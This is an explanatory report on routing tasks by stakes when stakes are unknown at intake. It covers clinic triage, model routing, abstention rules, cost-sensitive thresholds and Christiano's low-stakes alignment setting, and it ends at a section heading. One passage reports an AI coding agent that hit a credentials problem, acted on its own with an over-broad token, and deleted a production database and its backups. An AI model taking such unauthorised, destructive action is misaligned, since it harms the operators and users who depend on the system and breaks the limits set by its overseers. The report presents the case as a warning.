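# Routing Tasks by Stakes When the Stakes Are Unknown at Assignment Time

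## Sorting tasks by consequence before anyone has handled them

Organisations that receive more work than their experts can review usually sort it on arrival. Routine items go to an automated reply or a clerk, and items where a mistake could do serious harm go to a qualified person. Hospitals call this triage, and crisis lines, content moderation teams and companies that run AI systems do much the same. Because the sorting happens before anyone has worked on an item, it depends on a guess about how serious the item will turn out to be.

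Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages from patients in a week, and 50 of them (0.5%) come from people who need a clinician quickly. One of those 50 people asks to move an appointment and mentions having a sore calf and trouble breathing since a flight. Together, these symptoms may mean that a blood clot has traveled from the leg to the lungs, which can be fatal. A sorter that labels the message "appointment request" sends it to the scheduling queue, where a clerk or a booking program offers a slot next week.

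The clinic is invented, but general practitioners (GPs) in England have described very similar cases. Since 1 October 2025, their contract has required them to accept online requests from 8am to 6.30pm. In Pulse's *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn*, Caroline Delves, a Norfolk GP, recalled a patient who used a change-of-address form to mention vomiting blood all weekend. Another patient, a 35-year-old man, wrote on a form for non-urgent conditions that he couldn't breathe, and when Delves rang him he couldn't swallow either. The practice had 70 other forms to look at and could have read his last.

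Nobody has measured well how common this is. The BMA's *Survey of GP practices in England reveals over half of practices reporting* (2025) drew answers from 1,341 practices, 70% of which said they had received medically inappropriate requests, mostly urgent ones submitted as routine. The BMA is a doctors' union in dispute with the government over this change, and its figure counts practices that reported the problem, not patients who were harmed. The government said practices should tell patients with urgent problems to phone or come in. That works for patients who know their problem is urgent and act on it. Some practices told the BMA that when the software declined urgent requests, patients changed their answers and submitted again.

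Here, a *case* is any message, call, conversation or agent task. *Intake* is the moment when a case arrives and a person or system assigns it, and its *route* is the handler and queue it goes to. A case's *stakes* are, roughly, how much depends on handling it well, and a case is *critical* when its stakes are high enough that it should reach a qualified person quickly. An *escalation trigger* is a rule or model that moves a case to a higher-priority route, at intake or later.

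### From the battlefield to the inbox

The word triage comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Turner and Shah (2024), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, credit the modern practice to Larrey, a French military surgeon of the Napoleonic Wars. Larrey's rule was to treat the most seriously wounded first, whatever their rank. Ambulance services and emergency departments began adopting the idea in the 1960s. Many emergency nurses now rate each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale from 1998 based on how ill the patient is and how many resources their care will probably need.

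As triage spread, the people doing it had less and less information. Larrey could see the wound, and an emergency nurse can take a pulse. A nurse on a telephone line or a counsellor on a crisis helpline can't examine callers, but can still ask questions and hear whether they are short of breath. Someone sorting an inbox has only a few lines of text and can't ask anything before choosing a queue. Moderators who review reported posts are in a similar position, as is software that assigns requests to AI models or people.

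Medical inboxes also lack an agreed scale. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) knew of no accepted standard for medical urgency outside emergency medicine, and noted that clinicians of different specialties and experience mean different things by "urgent". They trained models to decide which of two messages should come first. This avoids drawing a line between urgent and routine, though a clinic still has to decide how far down the ranking someone must read today. Earlier automated sorters did draw lines, and one described in the paper used five bins: urgent, clinician, prescription refill, schedule and form. Only "urgent" is about consequence, while the others are about the kind of work the message needs, so the message about the calf belongs in both "urgent" and "schedule".

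When people sort messages, the route can depend on something as odd as the greeting. In most US practices, messages land in a shared pool, where triage nurses answer them or pass them on, according to *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race*. *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues of 3.6 million message threads in one health system. Messages that opened with the clinician's surname reached that clinician 38.7% of the time, against 25.7% for messages with no greeting. Messages of more than 200 words reached the clinician more than twice as often as very short ones. The summary's headline goes further than the evidence, because the study did not look for missed emergencies, and when a nurse answers a message well, the doctor doesn't need to see it.

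### Why sort so early

Much of the reason is volume. Researchers at NYU Langone Health analysed the records of about 140 million American patients and found that messages to clinicians rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that the annual rate rose from 0.99 to 2.50 messages per active patient over that period. Office visits also rose, by 17%, so the messages added to clinicians' existing work.

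If a nurse needs two minutes per message, reading the clinic's 10,000 messages takes 333 hours, a week's work for eight or nine nurses. Many of the messages need no clinical training; AJMC cites earlier research that put the administrative share above 30%. Reading messages in order of arrival also makes the patient with the clot wait behind everyone who wrote earlier about a repeat prescription.

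Finding out which cases are serious is a large part of the work. Dave Triska, a GP partner in Surrey, told Pulse that even if most online requests are trivial, someone has to go through them all to learn which ones aren't. Another GP reported 340 to 400 medical triages on a Monday, and said that by 5pm it was hard to concentrate on the septic or suicidal patients among them. Sorting requests quickly at intake reduces this work because the person sorting looks at each one less closely.

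### Two errors and four measures

A sorter can make two kinds of error. *Under-triage* gives a critical case a lower priority than it needs, as when the message about the calf goes to scheduling. *Over-triage* gives a routine case a higher priority than it needs, as when a nurse interrupts urgent work to call someone whose calf hurts after a football match. Over-triage can also delay critical cases, though its harm is less obvious than that of a missed clot. Each needless escalation takes a nurse's time, and with enough of them, critical cases have to wait even in the urgent queue.

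Now suppose the clinic installs a trigger that escalates 443 messages in the week, with these results:

| | Critical | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45 | 398 | 443 |
| Not escalated | 5 | 9,552 | 9,557 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

In the table, the *base rate* is the share of all cases that are critical, 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of critical cases that the trigger escalates, 45 of 50, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of routine cases that it escalates, 398 of 9,950, or 4%. *Precision* is the share of escalated cases that are critical, 45 of 443, or about 10%.

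So a trigger that catches nine critical cases in ten, and disturbs only one routine case in 25, still sends the nurses almost nine false alarms for every real one. The low base rate is responsible. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In an emergency department where one patient in five is critical, the same trigger would have a precision of 85%. Gatto and colleagues point out that emergencies are far rarer in patient messages than in emergency departments, so a tool that works well in an emergency department can produce more false alarms than the staff reading patient messages can handle.

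Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is a bad guide here. A sorter that labels every message routine is right 9,950 times in 10,000, or 99.5%, but it misses all 50 messages that should be escalated. The trigger in the table gets 9,597 labels right, or 96%, so a manager who chose by accuracy would pick the first sorter.

### Routing by cost and routing by stakes

In the AI industry, "routing" can also mean model routing, in which a program reads each request and picks which of several language models should answer it, mostly to avoid paying for a large model where a small one would do. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) groups the methods into six families. They rely on estimated difficulty, human preferences, clusters of similar requests, reinforcement learning, a model's own confidence, or trying a small model first and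 moving up if its answer looks weak. These systems trade off quality against cost, and none of the six families is based on how much damage a wrong answer would do.

A task's difficulty doesn't determine its stakes. A maths puzzle can be very hard even when nothing important depends on the answer. The message about the calf is easy because a nurse would recognise the warning signs at once, and most current language models probably would too if asked about them. A router that sorts by difficulty would be following its own criterion correctly if it sent the request to the cheapest model, which would then move the appointment successfully.

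Commercial routers probably don't track difficulty, let alone stakes. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of them in 14 settings, and none beat a weighted coin toss between two well-chosen models at the same cost. The researchers work at a company, Fastino Labs, and the router they built for the paper didn't beat the coin toss either. They explain that routers are usually judged by accuracy for a given cost, with every answer counting the same. By that standard, a request is worth escalating when the strong model is much more likely than the weak one to get it right. Both models succeed on easy requests and fail on the hardest, so the gain is largest somewhere in the middle. This standard gives little reason to escalate the hardest requests, and none to escalate an easy one, even if somebody's life depends on it.

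Averages cause a related problem. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) define the router's goal as minimizing expected cost while keeping average quality at or above a floor. In their example, the large model is always right, and the cheap one is right on 99% of requests but fails on every question about one kind of drug interaction, which make up the other 1%. Sending everything to the cheap model meets a target of 99% of the large model's quality but fails every patient who asks about that interaction. The clinic's 99.5% sorter has the same problem. Elbakoury and colleagues treat risk as a policy decision about which failures an operator will accept, separate from any estimate of difficulty. They write that most production systems implement it as a fixed rule that sends certain classes of request, such as medical or legal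 ones, to the strongest model. That helps when the class is visible, but the clinic's sorter has already filed this message under appointments, so a rule for medical questions never fires.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, put consequence into the sum itself. To the price of computation, retries and human review they add a term for failures,

Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the probability of failure type *k* and *L*ₖ the damage it does. Two messages may each have a 1% chance of going wrong, but if one failure means a duplicate form and the other an untreated clot, they deserve different routes. For harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as severe clinical errors, the framework drops the price and caps the probability instead. This is the right quantity to care about, but somebody has to estimate it before anyone has handled the case. Abbas and colleagues give that job to a low-cost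 gate at the front, and ask that escalation stay possible after a model has produced its answer. The second provision matters more than it may seem to, because the gate has the same few lines of text to read as the clinic's sorter.

ChatGPT has used one mechanism to route both conversations that show distress and conversations that need extra thinking. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that, whichever model the user had picked, some conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, compared this to the company's existing routing of conversations that needed extra thinking, and said that the switch happened message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router for free users, saying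 that they preferred the standard chat. The Decoder pointed to the expense of reasoning models as another factor, and reported that the withdrawal also ended distress routing for those users.

The clinic still has to assign the message about the calf before anyone knows how serious it is. This raises the question of how wrong labels do harm, including which critical cases end up in routine queues, what happens to them there, and how needless escalations affect everyone else. It also raises the question of how to train a trigger that corrects the labels, and how to check it afterwards. The trigger is hard to check because the clinic sees only the top row of its table, the escalated messages. Nurses read those 443 messages and find the 45 critical ones. Nobody reads the other 9,557 with the same care, so the clinic can't tell whether it missed five patients or fifty.

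## What stakes are and how they can be unknown

If the patient with the sore calf has a clot, a nurse who reads the message today can send them to hospital, while a clerk who offers a slot next week may be offering it too late. If they have only pulled a muscle, next week is fine. The stakes of a case are the difference that handling makes, meaning the loss under the worst available way of handling it minus the loss under the best. For a case *x*, ways of handling it *a*, and a loss *L*,

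stakes(*x*) = maxₐ *L*(*a*, *x*) − minₐ *L*(*a*, *x*).

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, have used a formula like this since at least 2018. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) credits Amir and Amir with scoring a situation's importance as the expected reward after the best action minus the expected reward after the worst. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the score to a small Pac-Man game. When the goal is to eat, the positions with high importance scores are those where Pac-Man is right beside the food, because one move there makes a large difference.

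The stakes of a case depend on which acts count as "available". A clerk could answer any message with advice to drink bleach, and if that counted, every case would have enormous stakes. In *What's a(t) stake?* (2024), the philosopher Peter Baumann counts only feasible acts, which for a clinic are the responses its staff and software might realistically give, including mistakes. Baumann also sets aside what he calls event-stakes. A homeowner in a tornado's path has a great deal at stake but can do nothing about it, and routing the case differently would not help.

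The formula uses the facts of the case, whether or not anyone knows them. Baumann describes a fork in the road where one path leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the traveller has no idea which is which. The two paths have the same expected value, so on Baumann's account very little depends on the choice. But if stakes are measured by where the paths actually lead, they are very high. Measuring them this way suits triage better, because a traveller who thought the choice trivial would have no reason to stop and ask for directions.

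A sorter can only estimate this quantity, so an intake label is a proxy for it. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for software agents. It defines an agent's "true criticality" as the reward the agent would lose, on average, by acting at random for a few steps. Calculating this requires simulating the future, so a running agent has to rely on a proxy computed from what it has observed so far.

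### Difficulty, uncertainty, severity and urgency

A few test cases show what the definition leaves out. The losses below are invented, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100.

| Case | Loss with the best handling | Loss with the worst handling | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard trivia question | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy dosing question | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Untreatable illness | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| Password reset, ordinary customer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
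| Password reset, customer hiding from an abuser | 0 | 90 | 90 |

*Difficulty*, the chance that a handler gets a case wrong, is a poor guide to stakes. A question about an obscure cricketer of the 1920s, like the maths puzzle earlier, can be very hard with almost nothing at stake. In the dosing question, a patient asks whether to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, daily or weekly. Any nurse knows that the answer is weekly, but daily doses can kill. *Model uncertainty*, or how unsure a model is of its own answer, is no better a guide. A good model would be unsure about the cricketer and sure about the methotrexate, so a router that escalated on uncertainty alone would send the nurse the cricket question instead of the dosing question.

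*Severity* is how bad things remain under the best handling. The untreatable illness has a severity of 80 whichever route is chosen. The other 15 points represent the considerable value of pain relief and honest conversation. But a sorter that ranked patients by severity would put this patient ahead of the one with the clot, who can still be saved.

*Urgency* is how fast the loss grows with delay. The six-level scale that Gatto and colleagues built for patient messages mostly measures urgency, running from emergency care now, through care today or within three days, to no care at all. Their example of a visit that can wait is a cough that has come and gone for a month. That patient can wait until next week but still needs to be seen, because a few such coughs turn out to be lung cancer. A case can therefore have low urgency and high stakes.

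Two password reset requests may be identical word for word but have very different stakes. For most customers, a botched reset means an hour's annoyance. For a woman whose violent ex-partner still reads her old email, a confirmation sent there could tell him where she is. A routine letter has led to a similar disclosure. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), reprimanded Charnwood Borough Council for posting a letter with a domestic abuse victim's new address to the home she had shared with her ex-partner, who opened and read it.

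### Four ways stakes can be unknown

The calf message doesn't quite belong here, because its warning signs are in the text and a better classifier would catch them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built detectors for this kind of case. They defined an interaction as high-stakes when the text indicates that serious harm might follow. To keep the labels clean, they dropped examples that a language model had scored from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes. That is a sensible way to train a detector, but we can learn little from it about cases where the text doesn't settle how high the stakes are.

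People often leave the stakes out of what they write. Zou, McDonald and colleagues, in *The Role of Computer Security Customer Support in Helping Survivors* (2021), searched 18,900 support cases at a security company for phrases such as "ex-husband" and "stalk". They ended up with 53 cases in which the customer clearly identified an intimate partner as the attacker. Even in those cases, the support agents mostly treated the problem as technical. One customer wrote that it had almost driven them to suicide, and the agent told them not to worry about their devices if they had the company's product installed. A keyword search can't find customers who never mentioned a partner, so their number is unknown.

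Longer messages would only partly help. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge rated the safety of health and money advice from three chatbots. Its ratings averaged about 5 out of 7 when it had no information about the user, and about 3 when it was given details showing that the user was highly vulnerable. The researchers then added up to five personal facts to each question, choosing either facts that users said they would disclose or facts that professionals thought most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The researchers didn't validate the judge against human experts, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate. A classifier that reads only the text might learn that one reset in so many thousand is dangerous, but someone has to ask to find out which one.

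In other cases the evidence exists in a record the sorter doesn't see. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, an AI judge rated the replies once in isolation and once with a profile built from the user's earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk with the profile. The change was largest for fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%. Fasting or lifting weights, though harmless for most people, is dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. These are a model's ratings of advice, and nobody followed up on what happened to the users, but they show that a conversation's topic gives little information about its risk.

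The remedy is access to the record, but the sorter also has to use it. Gatto and colleagues asked models which of two patients needed attention first, with and without the patients' records. The clinicians who labelled the pairs had found the records useful for breaking close ties, but most of the models gained little from them. One rose from 70% to 73% correct, and another fell from 62% to 59%. With 435 pairs, changes that small could be chance. After Charnwood, the ICO recommended a simpler measure, putting an alert on the file when staff need to be especially careful with someone.

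Sometimes the stakes aren't settled when a task is assigned. A student asks a chatbot for help with an essay and, two hours into the same conversation, writes about wanting to die. There may have been no sign of this at the start, in the request or in any record. Even a perfect classifier at intake could only give the probability of such a change, so a person or a program has to check the conversation again later to catch it.

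Finally, the stakes can depend on how the case is handled. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it alone. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions.

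That task would have looked routine from its description. The danger came from the token, which let the agent delete everything while doing a small job. Narrower permissions would have helped by lowering the stakes, whereas a better classifier of task descriptions would not have helped. Even afterwards, it was unclear how much damage the agent had done. The founder was piecing data together from payment records, calendars and email, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the hosting company, Railway, said it had restored the database.

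### The argument for sorting at intake

Organisations rarely spell out why one look on arrival should be enough. The practice seems to rest on four premises:

1. A case has fixed stakes when it arrives.
2. The evidence at intake reveals them.
3. One threshold can balance under-triage against over-triage.
4. If a case takes the wrong route, someone can correct that in time.

If all four held, sorting once would be plainly right, since it saves expert time and any mistakes are cheap.

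The student and the coding agent are counterexamples to the idea that stakes are fixed. Early sorting can sometimes still rely on averages. Insurers price policies without knowing which houses will burn, and a clinic can assign each message the average stakes of similar messages. This works for the student, as long as someone checks again later. It works less well for the agent's task, because the average depends on who gets the task and with what permissions. The sorter would have to estimate how much could go wrong on each route before choosing one, instead of measuring the stakes first and then looking up the route.

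Two password resets can have different stakes but identical text, and a sorter that reads only the text must treat them alike. Intake evidence can still help by shifting the odds, but it shifts them a lot for the calf message and hardly at all for resets. If one reset in 10,000 comes from someone in hiding, escalation protects that person only if staff review all 10,000. It takes less work to make the routine process safe for everyone, such as by never sending new details to an old address. The ICO's recommendations included a proper process for address changes, which would have protected the woman in Charnwood even if no one had known about her ex-partner.

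A single threshold works poorly when misses differ so much in severity. A nurse's glance takes a few minutes whatever the message says, while a missed message may mean a late form or a death, so a cutoff that suits the forms is far too high for the clots. Part of the trouble is that a threshold reflects only a ratio. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, imagines two people who each choose between two boxes, one of which contains money. The prize is £1 for one person and £1,000 for the other. Both should pick box A once they think it at least as likely as not to hold the money. The threshold depends on the loss from being wrong relative to the gain from being right, and that ratio is one to one in both cases, so the thousandfold difference in the prize doesn't affect it. The clinic could keep a single threshold by setting it on expected loss, as in the sum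 from Abbas and colleagues, but only for misses whose harm it can quantify.

The premise about correction depends on how fast the harm arrives. Gatto and colleagues assume that clinicians get to every message within two or three business days, and they mention that some health systems require a reply within 72 hours. A month-old cough can wait that long, but a clot may not, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In software, engineers can often buy time with a delay before deletion or a backup that the agent can't reach. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* suggests measuring the time available by counting the random actions an agent could take before the chance of losing more than a set amount reaches 5%. A clinic could ask how many hours a case can sit in the wrong queue. A clot can't wait many hours, and engineers can't delay the harm as they can in software. The premise also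 requires somebody to notice the error, and the clerk who next opens the message about the calf may not know what to look for.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

One definition from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want, accounts for the time needed to correct a system. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". All that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

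In the formal version, ρ is an upper bound on how much expected utility can differ between two outputs at any one step, assuming the system behaves well afterward. This is the stakes formula applied to the most consequential decision the system will face. The latency *k* is roughly the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. The product ρ*k* is then the most damage the system can do before retraining can correct it, and the setting is low-stakes when this product is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano's goal is a system whose total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with one that does what people want, is at most on the order of ρ*k*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision is then at most on the order of ρ*k*/√*T*, which approaches zero as *T* grows.

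Christiano offered this as a simplification to work on first, leaving catastrophes for later. He also warned that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

The clinic is far from this setting. If it retrains its sorter every four weeks, 40,000 messages arrive between updates, about 200 of them critical, and ρ is at least the loss of a life. The sorter's average may look excellent by the end of the year, but that won't help the patient with the clot if the sorter misroutes that patient's message in the first week.

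It is hard to know that any stream of cases is low-stakes in Christiano's sense. The fitness questions and the Norfolk patient who mentioned vomiting blood on a change-of-address form show that topic is a poor guide. Sampling also gives limited assurance. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen messages and find nothing critical, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is critical. At 10,000 messages a week, there could still be about ten critical ones every week. Nor can a sample bound ρ, because ρ depends on the worst case in the stream, which may be one that nobody read.

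Limiting what the handler can do can limit part of the stakes. An agent with read-only access can't delete a database. But a handler can also do harm by missing something. The clerk with the Norfolk form had little power to hurt anyone, and the risk was that they would update the address and do nothing else. So a stream is known to be low-stakes only if the handler can do little damage and the cases can't contain somebody's emergency. Removing duplicate photographs from a backed-up archive probably qualifies, but handling a public form with a free-text box doesn't, because someone could describe an emergency in the box.

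## Selective prediction and the choice to act, ask or abstain

A clinic that can't rule out emergencies in its inbox can at least let its sorter leave some messages unclassified. In *selective prediction*, a model labels the cases it is sure enough about and abstains on the others, which usually go to a person. How sure it needs to be depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

### Chow's rule

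C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, an abstention costs *d*, and a right label costs nothing. If the most probable label has probability *p*, using it costs 1 − *p* on average. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, so the model should

abstain when *p* < 1 − *d*.

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as making an error, the model should answer only when its answer has at least an 80% chance of being right. Above that threshold the exact probability doesn't matter. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model following this rule never abstains if abstaining is more than half as bad as an error.

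The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. For triage, the bigger problem is that the rule penalizes all errors equally.

### Coverage and calibration

*Coverage* is the share of cases that a model decides for itself, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those that it gets right. To draw a *risk-coverage curve*, an analyst sorts the cases from most to least confident and plots the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low and climbs. In an example from *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), software assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways. Its accuracy was 35% at full coverage, 86% on the 8% of stays where it was most confident, and 98.6% on the top 0.9%.

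Selective accuracy tells you very little if it is reported without coverage. *Inherited Weights* (2026) warns that a model can raise its score by refusing. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of power-line inspection, describes the same loophole in cost calculations, where a model can look safer by abstaining more if abstaining is free. Its remedy is to count the cost of a manual review for each abstention.

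*Calibration* is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a sorter is well calibrated, about 2% of the messages to which it gives a 2% chance of being critical are critical. A well-calibrated sorter can still be bad at ranking cases. If 0.5% of the messages in the clinic's inbox are critical, a sorter that gave every message a 0.5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which ones to read.

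The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. An analyst groups cases by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting by group size. Doku's hospital software had an error of about three percentage points, which is good by ordinary standards. But the clinic may need to tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, and an average over thousands of routine messages reveals little about that. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops scoring rules for this kind of problem. These rules can penalise underestimating the probability of a rare event more than overestimating it by the same factor.

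### When abstaining by confidence helps

Doku's theorem gives the condition under which a stricter confidence threshold never lowers selective accuracy. There must be no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the model is more accurate than it is above that band. The condition holds if expected accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Doku concedes that this is close to requiring that confidence be a reliable guide to accuracy.

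The more useful part of the paper is about when the condition fails. *Structural* uncertainty comes from having too little data, as with a new customer or a rare diagnosis. *Contextual* uncertainty comes from something the model doesn't observe, such as a change in somebody's tastes. Doku hypothesizes that abstaining based on confidence works when uncertainty is mostly structural and is unreliable when it is mostly contextual.

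The main test used film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation dataset. The system measured its confidence by counting the ratings it already had for a film or a user. With new users, withholding the least confident quarter of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points, and the error fell with each increase in the share withheld. Doku then trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones. Withholding the least confident tenth lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035, which is worse than never abstaining. The count of old ratings did not show which users with many ratings had since changed their preferences.

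Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings didn't help, since a new threshold can't add information that the score lacks. With a different score, the error fell to 1.001. Doku trained five copies of the model from different random starts and withheld the predictions on which the copies disagreed most.

In three online shopping and advertising datasets, visitors in higher confidence tiers were more likely to buy. In one of them, a hand-weighted score had at first produced an inversion, with low-tier visitors more likely to buy than medium-tier visitors, but a simple model trained on the same features removed it. The hospital data had no inversions.

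The evidence for the contextual failure comes mainly from one film dataset, and Doku ran every test on past data. The hospital result is also somewhat circular as support for the hypothesis. Doku calls the hospital uncertainty structural mainly because abstention worked smoothly there, which is what the hypothesis was supposed to explain.

Still, the distinction fits the password resets well. A sorter that has handled thousands of them will be very confident about the next one, even if it comes from someone in hiding, and handling more resets won't correct that confidence.

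A gate that passes Doku's check may still be unsafe, because the check weights all errors equally. If the clinic's 9,000 most confident labels included 20 missed emergencies, that band would still be 99.8% accurate and would probably rank as the best band.

### Thresholds when costs differ

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost and not the most probable one. Say that a missed critical case costs the clinic 500 units and a nurse's review costs 5. If a message has probability *p* of being critical, leaving it in the routine queue costs 500*p* on average, so the clinic should escalate it when

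500*p* > 5, or *p* > 1%.

A message that the model rates as 98% likely to be routine has a 2% chance of being critical. Leaving it unreviewed carries an expected loss of 10 units and reviewing it a loss of 5, so it should go to a nurse, even though many people would regard 98% as safe.

As with the cricket and methotrexate questions, confidence alone can put messages in the wrong order:

| Message | Confidence in the label | Cost if the label is wrong | Expected cost of leaving it | Review for 5? |
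|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription refill or scheduling request | 60% | 2 | 0.8 | No |
| Question about a form | 98% | 20 | 0.4 | No |
| Appointment request with a possible clot | 98% | 500 | 10 | Yes |

By confidence alone, the refill request would go to the nurse first, and the form and the clot would tie.

The review cost should include the delay to other messages as well as the nurse's time. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem using the *shadow price*, an economics term for the value of one more unit of a limited budget. If the nurses have so little time that the review cost rises to 20 units, the threshold rises to 4% and the 2% message stays in the routine queue.

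Often nobody knows what a miss would cost. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it costs 100 units and a 10% chance that it costs 5,000. The average is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 590,

and the threshold falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. A manager who used the most likely cost, 100, would set the threshold at 5%. The unlikely outcome contributes 500 of the 590 units, so the threshold depends mostly on a figure that the clinic has rarely had a chance to observe.

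Using the average also assumes that high-cost cases are as easy to spot as low-cost ones. Suppose 45 of the clinic's 50 critical messages contain obvious warning signs and cost 100 units each if missed. The other five cost 5,000 each and are among 1,000 bland requests that look alike. A well-calibrated model gives each of those 1,000 messages a 0.5% chance of being critical. Multiplied by the average cost of 590, that comes to 2.95 units, less than the cost of a review, so the clinic reviews none of them. But missing a critical message in this group costs 5,000, so the true expected cost of leaving each one unreviewed is 25 units, five times the cost of a review.

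The correct quantity for a message *x* is

P(critical | *x*) × E[cost | critical, *x*],

where the second factor also depends on *x*. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* addresses this problem, noting that a system has to estimate both factors and that in general they aren't independent. In triage there is a further difficulty with the data. Staff learn what critical cases cost mostly from the ones they recognise, so a cost estimate based on their records will describe the 45 obvious messages and not the five bland ones.

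### Asking a question first

The clinic can also write back. Take the message with a 2% chance of being critical, and suppose that a question such as "Are you short of breath?" costs 1 unit of everyone's time. One time in ten the answer raises the probability to 18%, and otherwise it lowers it to about 0.2%. (These average out to 2%, as they must.) After a worrying answer the clinic pays 5 for a review. After a reassuring one it leaves the message in the routine queue, at an expected cost of about 1.1. In total,

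1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 2.5,

compared with 5 for an immediate review and 10 for doing nothing.

Decision theorists call the saving from a question, before subtracting the loss from asking it, the *value of information*. Here it is about 3.5 units, so the question would be worth asking if the loss from asking were smaller than that. A question has value only if some answer would change what the clinic does, so there is no point in asking if the message would go to a nurse whatever the patient replied.

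The figure of 2.5 assumes that patients answer. Suppose that 30% don't, and that they are no more likely than the others to be critical. If the clinic reviews their messages, the total rises to about 3.5, and asking is still worthwhile. If it treats silence as reassurance, the total is about 5, and asking achieves nothing. The total could be even higher, because somebody with a clot may be too ill to reply. Patients may also answer untruthfully, as some did, according to the BMA's survey, when the software turned away urgent requests.

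A second assumption is that review catches every critical case. If nurses miss one in ten, the expected loss is 6 units for immediate review and about 3.4 for asking first, so asking first is still better here. But the threshold for review rises from 1% to 1.1%, and it would be 2% if nurses missed half. (Comparing the model's errors with the reviewer's is the subject of *learning to defer*.) The calculation also ignores the harm caused by waiting for a reply. If the wait adds more than about 140 units of harm to each critical case that the question uncovers, immediate review has the lower expected loss. Harm on that scale seems quite likely when the patient may have a clot.

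*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into language-model agents. The agent estimates the probability of each possible situation, predicts the possible answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. One test was a version of Twenty Questions in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives, which included confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

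The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 per question it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. It relies on the model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals. Its estimates of a question's value may therefore be least reliable in medicine, where a wrong decision not to ask matters most. The tests also limited the agent to closed questions and a known list of diseases, whereas a clinic's inbox has no such list and the evidence may arrive over many turns.

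### What statistical guarantees cover

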